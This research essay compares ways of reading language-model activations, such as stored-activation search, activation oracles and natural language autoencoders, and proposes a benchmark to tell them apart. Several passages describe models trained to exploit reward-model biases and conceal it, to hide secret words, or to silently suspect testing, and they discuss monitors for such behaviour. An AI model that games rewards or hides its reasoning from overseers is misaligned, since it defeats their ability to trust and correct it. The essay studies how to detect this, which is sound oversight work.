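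This second stage needs no questions with known answers, so it can reward any information in the activation that can be put into words. Much of that information is still the input text. A description of under 500 tokens cannot copy a longer text in full, but some descriptions quote parts of it word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track training.

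They also fine-tuned verbalizers into activation oracles to test whether learning to reconstruct activations teaches a more general skill. These oracles did better than ones fine-tuned directly from Claude. But oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding words often did as well with less compute, and more reinforcement learning did not reliably help. There is therefore little sign that learning to reconstruct activations improves question answering more than learning to reproduce the preceding words does.

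### An audit without the training data

HARP's experiments did not include NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own audit of a flawed model partly compares NLAs with search, but its agents searched training documents by their words rather than by stored activations.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score an assistant's replies during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. An auditing agent had to discover that the model's odd habits came from its knowledge of such biases.

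The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on ordinary text that did not include the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could still find the cause without access to the audited model's training data. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the reply, and found mentions of known reward-model biases.

The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, including the one about chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier version of the audit, Bricken and colleagues found that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to suggest that an SAE may be little more than a complicated way to search its training data, which is very close to the database view.

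Search also did well when the agent looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, often queried "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. Adding the NLA gave them no benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later stages mostly searched that data and did worse, but they improved when they also had an NLA.

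The NLA's training text did not mention the study, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the audited model, which had already learned about it. The verbalizer could therefore mention the study using knowledge stored in its own weights, much as Qwen's oracle stated censored facts without receiving any activations. This hardly matters for an audit, since those weights came from the audited model, but it matters a great deal for finding out what the model was computing when it suggested the chocolate.

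One result suggests the activations did contribute. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often named specific biases but did not mention reward models. If the mentions of reward models had come from the verbalizer's weights alone, I would expect the choice of layer to make less difference. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a better test.

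HARP would probably have done poorly on this audit. Its store comes from the Pile, which dates from 2020, when few texts discussed reward models. Its nearest records might have been about grading or bias in general, and the agent would have had to guess the rest.

### False claims and what reconstruction rewards

NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning even as reconstruction improved. For example, when the input was a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

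Broad themes in the descriptions were right more often than names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and confirm anything important by another method.

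Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training target. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true. For example, if a target model read only letters written in French or German, the verbalizer could write "the writer is angry" for every French letter and "the writer is calm" for every German one. The reconstructor would learn which activation goes with which sentence, and the pair could score well even if every statement about mood were false.

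The loss doesn't rule this out. The summaries used at the start make such a code unlikely, and the style penalty makes one less likely to develop later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowered the FVE. That is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, but a code that relied on the meaning of a phrase such as "the writer is angry" would survive translation.

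A stronger check is to edit a description and see how the target model's behavior changes. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. In another case, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

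Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but they point out that the added vector carries the content of the edit. The model may respond as if someone had told it that even numbers are penalized. So the experiment does not establish that the original description was right to call this a belief about rewards.

Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to the NLA's most important use, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Researchers using the NLA found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any. The signs became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld note that a representation of benchmark formatting would show the same pattern.

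Formatting is a less plausible explanation for another check, in which the researchers steered Opus with a vector built from a prompt that told it about the testing. The signs of suspicion rose and fell with the steering, as expected. But the NLA might have picked up the topic of testing rather than a belief that Opus was being tested.

I think the critique is right about what reconstruction can prove, and the flat rate of false claims supports it. The descriptions can still be useful as leads, since the audit's agents found a real cause with them. But a search has a clear advantage because every record it returns is a real passage that produced the stored activation. The passage may be irrelevant, or the agent may misread it, but anyone can read it and judge.

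### Predicting the effect of a patch

Experiments on the target model can supply answers that are not in any text. Belinda Li and colleagues trained some explainers to label features and others to predict the results of activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of a model with one from another run.

For example, the target model is given "Paris is the capital of" and would normally continue with "France". The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of" and copy the activation at one token, averaged over a block of layers, into the Paris run. The answer may change to "Italy" or stay the same, depending on the token and the layers. The explainer receives the Paris sentence, the copied activation and where it was inserted, but not the Rome sentence. It must predict whether the answer changes and what it will be.

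The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right on both counts.

| Explainer | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| Copy of the target, trained without the activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| Copy of the target, untrained | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Training taught the explainers something, although some of their gain over the untrained copies may come only from learning the required answer format. Little of the gain depended on the inserted activation, which added only 4.1 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. An explainer without the activation can still learn where in a sentence a patch tends to matter. The sentence also narrows the possible answers, since one about a capital will nearly always end with the name of a country.

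A copy of Qwen without the activation scored higher (59.9) than Llama with it (54.1). Most of Qwen's advantage at explaining itself must therefore come from something other than reading the activation, most likely its starting weights, which already determine how Qwen would complete the original sentence.

These explainers learned facts about the target model that are not in stored text, but this is weak evidence that they read activations better than a search could. A search could store the same experiments, look up earlier patches at the same place in similar sentences, and report the usual result. Belinda Li and colleagues compared their patching explainers with untrained models and with one another, but not with this kind of lookup.

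Training might be more useful if its examples paired the same sentence and location with many inserted activations that led to different answers. Only the activation would distinguish these examples, so an explainer would have to read it to do well, and a lookup based on the sentence would fail.

### Predicting a model's own behaviour

Models can also learn to predict how they will respond to an edited prompt. Belinda Li and colleagues tried a simple version with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A". The explainer predicted how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen's accuracy at predicting its own answers rose from 30.2% to 62.7% with training. Llama's fell from 21.0% to 18.2%, although it got better at predicting whether the answer would change. Some models may be too weak for this kind of training to work.

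CHIVE found no benefit from reading activations when it compared tools, but it also produced much more varied training data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 22,000 investigations of its own odd behaviour. After each conversation, the model had to predict whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour. Claude Opus ran these investigations. To check whether the benefit came from Opus's greater ability, the researchers also had a much larger Qwen model investigate itself.

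Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including ones from an automated safety-testing tool that had supplied none of the training data. They also improved on questions with planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, although the training had not covered such questions. On the new investigations, they came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read only the conversation.

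Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. If a model could draw on its own internals, it should have predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, but neither did. Evidently, any model trained on the same records could learn what the training taught, so a search of past investigations might be able to use it too.

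A later paper, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), reports the opposite. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant, and trains it to answer questions about what the assistant did or will do. The correct answers come from the assistant's actual behaviour. Because the observer runs on the same weights, it has access to everything the assistant computed during the conversation.

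The observer's average AUC was 0.907 on five sets of tests that its training had not covered, including flattery of the user and lying under pressure. A more capable outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647. The paper presents their lower scores as evidence of privileged access.

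That gap probably overstates the benefit of sharing weights. The two larger models did much worse than the outside model, which had no training on Qwen, so either they were poor judges to begin with or the training suited them badly. The observer's lead of 0.079 over the outside model is a safer estimate, though it mixes the effects of training and shared weights. The observer also answered questions about what the assistant had done, while CHIVE's models had to predict the effect of a change, and a model's activations may well contain more information about the former.

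The observer looks the most likely of these methods to get past search, because its answers come from checked behaviour and it can use the whole computation instead of a few extracted vectors. This is a guess, since neither project's main results include a search of similar past cases.

### Using search and training together

Search and training have different weaknesses, so combining them could work better than using either alone. In the audit, agents that could search all the training data did better when they also had an NLA. The NLA gave them an idea they had not thought to search for, which they could then confirm in the documents.

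An oracle could also back up its answers with retrieved examples. Suppose it labels an activation as being about royalties. A search agent could collect stored activations from passages about royalties, build a direction from them, and measure how strongly the original activation points along it. This test would catch many invented details, and HARP already tests its guesses in much the same way.

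Training could also improve the search itself. HARP scores a stored activation x against a query q with a fixed formula, but a learned matrix W could change what counts as similar:

score = (Wq) · (Wx)

Training would adjust W so that two activations score highly when compared if they share the answer to some question, such as whether the model is lying, even when their topics differ. If W also shortened each vector from 3,584 numbers to 256, the store would be 14 times smaller. Khandelwal and colleagues have already shown, with a language model, how much a search can gain from learned vectors. The method would still return real passages as evidence, but it would depend on training, so its success would partly support training.

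An NLA's reconstructor could help in a similar way, by turning a written description into an activation to use as the search query. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training one model on several tasks at once, including reconstruction, answering questions and predicting the results of patching.

### What each method costs

HARP's store takes up about 186 gigabytes per layer, at 3,584 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. A billion activations would need about 7.2 terabytes.

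Computing them would take about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor (GPU) that managed 400 trillion operations a second. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 26 million tokens need about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The table compares this estimate with the resources reported for training. It leaves out the time needed to index a store.

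| Method | Computation before first use | Storage | Each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 26 million activations | about 20 minutes on one GPU | 186 GB per layer | up to 25 rounds with a language model |
| Search, 1 billion activations | about 12.5 GPU-hours | 7.2 TB per layer | up to 25 rounds with a language model |
| Activation oracle for Gemma 2 9B | about 12 GPU-hours | a small addition to the target model | one short answer |
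| NLA for Gemma 3 27B | 576 GPU-hours, plus the first stage | about 54 GB for the verbalizer | about 500 tokens |

An oracle thus takes about as much computation to train as a billion-activation store takes to fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi are right that HARP's small store takes much less computation, but 12 GPU-hours is not much for a research group. Their argument about computation is stronger against NLAs, even allowing for the larger target model in the table, and against SAEs trained on billions of activations.

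HARP needs more compute per reading. For a million activations, it could need 25 million rounds with a language model, while an oracle would write a million short answers and an NLA would write about 500 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, whereas SAEs and linear probes might need little enough compute to use throughout.

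Adding documents to a store takes little time or storage. A thousand more documents of the average length in HARP's store would take about five minutes to process and add 48 gigabytes. Training that relies on experiments is more expensive to extend because somebody has to run new ones. CHIVE's 28,330 investigations for Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000 in fees for Claude Opus alone, although a cheaper investigator could cut this by more than 90%. Collecting the same records for a search of past experiments would cost just as much.

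Unlike an oracle, HARP also returns a record that a researcher can check. The record contains the passages it found, its directions and a full history of its steps, so the researcher can see why HARP named a concept and test the direction on new text.

A tool that can read many activations with little compute suits monitoring, which has become a priority at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. The team has found translating activations into text more tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools on its deployed models. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

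One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If this trend continues, transcripts will reveal less, and a tool that reads activations could add more.

But Anthropic's use of these tools is not yet evidence that they add anything. The CHIVE team's post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* notes that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) do not include what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

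## How to build a benchmark that could settle it

No published test compares a trained tool with a strong search of that tool's own training records on questions that the input text doesn't answer. Researchers could build one with existing models and methods. They would have to start by giving the tool and the search the same records, because adding test items can't make up for a difference in data.

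### The same records and the same reader

The search should store exactly what the trained tool learned from, which includes the activations and their texts, labels, and any questions and answers. Otherwise search may win only because its store covers the test topics better, as HARP's did when it gained legal documents before the test on bills.

Training programs often compute activations as they go and then discard them, so someone would have to save them. The storage is manageable for an oracle, since the one in HARP's experiments learned from roughly 10 million activations, which would take up about 72 gigabytes.

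HARP's agent can also add records by running the target model on sentences it writes. The main comparison should exclude this feature. A separate run could allow it for both sides, so that an agent using an oracle can write its own test sentences too.

Every method must also use the same reader, the language model that turns evidence into an answer. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model turns an activation into text without access to the question, and a separate, unmodified model answers the question from that text alone.

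A benchmark could use this split for every method. The search would provide its passages, the SAE its labels and most strongly activating texts, and the oracle a description, all cut to the same length. Using the same reader for all of them would keep researchers from mistaking a better reader for a better tool. When an answer is wrong, they could also check whether the fact was missing from the evidence or the reader overlooked it.

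The split puts oracles at a disadvantage because they learn to answer specific questions, so the benchmark should also test them in their usual form. Researchers should choose the layer and settings separately for each method, using practice items that don't count towards the result. HARP's comparison instead used a layer that suited the SAE.

### Four kinds of search

The working definition asks whether a tool beats the best search, but nobody knows in advance which search is best. The benchmark should therefore run several, each with one more ability than the last:

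- The nearest-record search returns the label or answer stored with the most similar activation.
- The vote lets the ten most similar records each vote for their own answer, weighted by similarity.
- The search agent is a language model that reads the records and can give an answer that none of them contains.
- The agent with linear tools can also build directions, remove them from the activation and search again.

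Suppose the most similar record is about farming, with a cosine similarity of 0.70, and the next two are about beekeeping, with 0.65 and 0.60. The nearest-record search returns "farming", but if these three records voted with their similarities as weights, "beekeeping" would win by 1.25 to 0.70.

Running all four baselines protects against two opposite mistakes. One is to beat only the nearest record and claim to have beaten search, which is a risk with Belinda Li and colleagues' results. The other is to credit retrieval for success that comes from the agent's general knowledge. If the agent does far better than the vote on the same records, much of its success comes from the language model's ability to make sense of them.

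HARP made only a single query for the secret words, so its 73% there may understate what the full agent could do.

When a task has a fixed list of answers, the linear tools should include probes fitted to the stored labels, because probes are hard to beat. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle trained on a narrow task could usually match a linear probe but never significantly outperformed it.

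*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a larger gap. The researchers checked a verbalizer's claims about which words were in the text that produced an activation of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They then set a newly trained probe to find the same share of the words actually in the text as the verbalizer had. About 80% of the words the probe named were correct, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizer.

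The builders should also use the practice items to pick the best search. If they picked it after seeing the final scores, some of its lead would probably be due to luck.

### Controls

Even a fair win over search doesn't show where a tool's answers come from. Five further runs would help to find out.

One baseline should get the original text and the question, but no activation. If it does as well as the tool on an item, that item cannot show that the tool reveals privileged information. A copy of the target model should also be trained on the benchmark's questions, with the text in place of the activations, since an untrained baseline might do worse only because it hasn't practiced the task.

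The benchmark should include **an untrained verbalizer**, an unmodified copy of the target model that gets the activation and the question. It should have the same number of attempts as every other method. Its score measures what the language model can do without training on activations. In Belinda Li and colleagues' experiment, the searches needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 labelled features per layer to outperform such a verbalizer.

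Researchers train **a verbalizer from another model family** on the same records as the main tool. If it does as well, the task doesn't depend on a copy of the target's weights. Zhao and colleagues got this result with questions about short texts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.61 when reading its own activations, and a Qwen model half its size scored 0.62 on the same activations. The matrix that converts activations between models needs training on ordinary activations, or the other model may fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

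A shuffled-activation control keeps each question the same but pairs it with the activation from another item. A tool that reads activations should then give the other item's answer. If it still gives the original answer more often than chance, it is relying on the question. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends removing the activation, which catches the same fault. Shuffling seems slightly safer, because a tool that has always received an activation may behave oddly without one.

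One control is to **randomly initialise the target**. Researchers replace its weights with random numbers, rebuild the store and retrain the tool. If scores hardly fall, as Heap and colleagues sometimes found with SAEs, the scores mostly reflect the input text. This control takes the most computation, so using fewer records would be a reasonable compromise.

### Tasks that search should fail

Each task needs answers that researchers can check without trusting an interpretability tool, and a reason to expect search to do poorly. Search may succeed anyway, which would be as informative as failure would be.

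#### New combinations of known concepts

Suppose the records include passages about volcanoes and passages about weddings, but the builders have removed every passage about both. The test activation comes from a story about a wedding interrupted by an eruption, and the question is what the story's main topics are. The correct answer comes from the story.

An agent with linear tools could still succeed by finding the direction for weddings, removing it and then finding the one for volcanoes. A harder item would ask about a relation. "The planner sued the photographer" and "the photographer sued the planner" contain the same concepts, so a correct list of concepts would not reveal who sued whom. Search would need to find records with the same relation, regardless of who was involved.

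Meng and colleagues' method removes the input text entirely. They inserted the sum of two SAE directions, one for river names and one for overflowing, and their explainer wrote "river overflow". The directions' labels give the correct answer. But the sum may not resemble anything the target model computes, and the published cases are selected examples.

A benchmark should therefore report artificial and natural combinations separately. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly found that, for SAEs, rejecting artificial inputs and recognising real but unseen classes are different abilities.

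These items test only generalisation. Anyone who has the story can answer the natural ones, so a tool's success on them would not show that it had access to privileged information.

#### Invented facts in a fine-tuned model

Researchers tested tools on things planted in a model before activation oracles existed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Yuxiao Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in an image classifier. One made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they knew what the tools should find.

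Casper and colleagues also argue that a tool relying on a dataset cannot reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from it. This is a good reason to expect a search of stored activations to struggle with invented facts.

Builders could make a stricter version of PersonaQA by fine-tuning several copies of a language model on different facts about the same invented person. All the copies would then process the same prompt, which mentions only the person's name, but the correct answer would differ according to each copy's fine-tuning data. A tool that reconstructs the prompt, or guesses from the name, would give the same answer for every copy.

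*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to this. It applied NLAs trained only on the original models to copies fine-tuned to hide the secret word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs' descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In one example, the same prompt produced different readings in three copies, which text inversion cannot explain.

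Given HARP's result on secret words, search could probably tell many such copies apart too. Facts that are harder to sum up in one word might be a better test. Anthropic's *AuditBench* could supply some, since its 56 models cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and were all trained not to confess.

Before using an item, the builders should check that the fine-tuned copy knows the fact and that its activations contain it. Without this check, a verbalizer's low score is hard to interpret, as in Millicent Li and colleagues' test with invented people, where even linear probes did badly.

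#### Intermediate results

Here the target has to work something out without writing it down. The prompt might be "Add 38 and 47, then divide by 5. Reply with the final number only." The intermediate result is 85 and the final answer is 17.

The target might reach 17 without computing 85, so the builders need to check. They could run the same prompt with 48 in place of 38, which gives an intermediate result of 95, and copy the activation that seems to hold 95 into the original run. If the target then answers 19, the activation carries the intermediate result. Otherwise they should drop the item.

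A search might succeed by finding stored activations for the number 85. Any method that recovers the prompt could also do the sum, so the most useful items are those that the target gets wrong. If the correct sum is 85 but the target has reached 75 and is about to answer 15, a tool that reads the activation should report 75, while one that only recovers the prompt will probably report 85. The text-only control should include another copy of the target, because it may make the same mistake when it reads the prompt.

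In AObench, Bauer and colleagues interrupt a model while it is reasoning about a multiple-choice question and force it to answer at once. The oracle has to predict that answer from the activations. This gives the oracle's task a definite correct answer without assuming anything about the steps the model takes.

#### Effects of interventions

Suppose the target is answering a French letter with the formal "vous", and the researchers plan to remove a "formality" direction from its activations at layer 20. Will the reply switch to the informal "tu"? The researchers can get the correct answer by running the experiment many times.

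CHIVE edits prompts instead of activations, but two of its rules would be useful here. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took their false claims from hypotheses that the investigating agent thought worth testing, so a predictor cannot simply reject the implausible ones. They also let tools read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could intervene might run something close to the experiment instead of predicting its result.

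If the tool trained on the results of earlier experiments, the search must have them too. The search might then answer correctly by finding that removing formality at layer 18 had changed similar replies. To make this harder, the builders should hold out whole kinds of intervention, not just individual letters.

This task is the closest of the four to how people use interpretability in safety work. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* gives the example of a claim that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without that belief, which is a prediction about the result of an experiment.

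### Store size and distance

An average score over all the items would not show whether the tool has learned a general skill or its training data happens to cover the test items well. The builders should repeat the comparison with, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the training records, each time retraining the tool on those records and limiting the search to the same ones.

If the tool is a compressed database, search should catch up as the number of records grows, and might overtake it. If the tool has learned a general skill, it should stay ahead even when search has the full store. If it leads only when there are few records, that would show that training uses data efficiently, which is valuable, but searching a larger store could match the tool's results.

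Belinda Li and colleagues drew such curves for the nearest-record search. With 0.8% of the features, the search reached 55% of its final score, and the fine-tuned Llama reached 71% of its final score. Nobody has drawn them for an agent.

The builders should also group the items by their distance from the nearest record. These invented scores show what each view would predict.

| Percentage correct (invented) | Near a record | Middle | Far from any record |
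|---|---|---|---|
| Best search | 84 | 63 | 35 |
| Tool, if it is a compressed database | 82 | 61 | 34 |
| Tool, if it has a general skill | 82 | 77 | 70 |

Distance should be measured in two ways. One minus the cosine is an obvious choice, but search also uses the cosine to find its records, so the items in the most distant group will be those for which search finds the least similar records. The second measure should come from the texts, such as the number of records that mention the concept or combination.

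For fine-tuned models, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* has a measure called activation shift, which compares the activations for the same prompt and token before and after fine-tuning. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change about as large as the usual spread between neutral prompts. This would show how far a planted fact has moved an activation from its value in the original model.

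Distant items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to distance. Deleting records avoids this problem because the items stay the same. The builders could remove every record about bees, retrain the tool, and ask both methods the same questions about beekeepers as before. If the tool's score falls as much as the search's, the tool was relying on those records. If its score stays high, the untrained verbalizer's score helps to show how much of the remaining ability came from the language model's original training.

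Tasks also differ in how easy they are to guess. Before comparing gaps between tasks, the builders should put every score on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 1:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

### How many items

Suppose an oracle is truly right 80% of the time and the best search 73%, the same scores as in HARP's secret-word test. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. If each method gets its own independent trials, the number needed per method is

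n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.07² ≈ 570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. HARP's test had only 200 trials per method.

Giving both methods the same items can reduce this number. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between their scores. If the tool alone is right on a share b of the items and the search alone on a share c, the benchmark needs about

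n = 7.84 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

With b = 10% and c = 3%, the difference is still 7 points, but 200 items are enough. If the methods' mistakes are unrelated, b is 21.6% and c is 14.6%, and the formula gives 570 items again. Pairing therefore reduces the number of items needed only to the extent that both methods tend to fail on the same ones. Millicent Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, in their comparisons.

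Repeating prompts about the same secret word raises the number of trials needed. With ten prompts per word and a correlation of 0.5, the number rises by the same factor of 5.5 as before, so 200 paired trials become 1,100, spread over 110 words. In a paired test, the correlation is between the differences in the two methods' results on prompts about the same word. Writing more prompts for HARP's 20 words would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 20/0.5 = 40 independent trials.

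Unreliable grading makes differences harder to detect. When people checked 200 of the language-model grades in Belinda Li and colleagues' experiment, they agreed with about 81%. Of 100 answers with the lowest grade, only 27 were genuine failures by the explainer. Most of the others involved bad reference labels, inconsistent grading or features that were very hard to predict.

If a grader misjudged 10% of both right and wrong answers, a real difference of 7 points would appear as 5.6, and the number of trials needed would rise from 570 to about 1,020. Questions with a single checkable answer are therefore worth using even if they are somewhat less realistic.

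Testing the four tasks separately creates four chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk by four (a Bonferroni correction) raises the required sample size from 570 to about 810.

The database view predicts that the two methods will tie, but failing to detect a difference does not establish a tie. The builders should decide beforehand what counts as a tie, perhaps a difference of less than 5 points, and require the whole 90% interval for the difference to fall within that range. If the methods perform equally well overall but disagree on 13% of the items, testing both on the same 450 or so items gives an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

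### One item, worked through

This example is invented, including the scores. One fine-tuned copy of the target has learned that a fictional person, Odile Marrow, is a beekeeper, and another has learned that she is a locksmith. Both receive the prompt "My name is Odile Marrow. What should I do this weekend?" Each method then has to pick the user's job from the same list of 25, so guessing would be right 4% of the time.

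The middle column shows each method's answer for the copy in which Odile is a beekeeper. The last column shows each method's score over 400 such items, each about a different person.

| Method | Answer for Odile | Correct over 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest record | teacher | 6% |
| Vote of ten records | teacher | 9% |
| Search agent | gardener | 21% |
| Agent with linear tools | beekeeper | 38% |
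| Trained oracle | beekeeper | 52% |
| Input text only | nurse | 4% |
| Untrained verbalizer | gardener | 15% |
| Verbalizer from another family | beekeeper | 47% |
| Oracle with the other copy's activation | locksmith | 4% |
| Oracle for a randomly initialised target | nurse | 4% |

The nearest record is a passage in which a teacher introduces herself to a class, and most of the others are introductions too. The search agent finds that a few of them mention gardens. The agent with linear tools removes a direction for introductions, searches again, and finds passages about hives and honey.

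The oracle leads the best search by 14 points. If the oracle alone was right on 92 of the 400 items and the search alone on 36, the 95% interval for the difference is about 9 to 19 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the builders had run only the nearest-record search, they would have reported a lead of 46 points.

The text-only score shows that the prompt does not reveal the jobs. When the oracle gets the locksmith copy's activation, it answers "locksmith", so its answer depends on the activation, not the name. The untrained verbalizer scores 15%, so training on activations matters a good deal. The verbalizer from another family also beats the search, by 9 points, so most of the oracle's lead does not depend on having the target's own weights.

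By the working definition, the oracle adds something on this task. But if, with a tenth of the records, the oracle had scored 45% and the search 24%, the gap would have narrowed from 21 points to 14 as the records increased, so search might catch up if given even more records.

The builders now delete the records about five of the jobs, including beekeeping, and retrain the oracle. On the items about those jobs, the search's score falls from 38% to 11%, and the oracle's falls from 52% to 48%. This suggests that the oracle learned a general skill rather than a compressed database, because it still names jobs that its training records no longer mention. If its score had fallen to 15%, the better explanation would be that training had compressed and stored those records.

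### What existing benchmarks include

Existing tests have several of these parts, but none has them all.

| Test | Strongest search | Text-only run | Untrained verbalizer | Answers missing from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP's four tasks | agent with linear tools, on different records | no | no | secret words and gender only |
| Belinda Li and colleagues' feature descriptions | nearest record, on the same records | not needed for features, which have no input text | yes | yes, for features |
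| Millicent Li and colleagues' PersonaQA | none, but includes a linear probe | yes | yes | yes |
| AObench | none | reported for one task | no | some tasks |
| CHIVE | none | yes | no | outcomes of edits, though their causes are visible |
| Zhao and colleagues' questions about texts | none | not in the main comparison | yes | no |

Apart from HARP's own tests, no benchmark published in 2026 seems to include a search of stored activations. Zhao and colleagues discuss HARP and note that it needs a large database, but they compare their method only with other verbalizers. They reran all of those verbalizers on the same data, so adding a search of their 165,760 training texts would take fairly little extra work.

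Balasubramanian and Feizi have released HARP's code, and Bauer and colleagues have released AObench's tasks. A good first experiment would give HARP's agent the oracle's training records, then run the agent and the oracle on AObench's test of identical words from different contexts. Text inversion helps little on that test, and nobody knows how well search would do.
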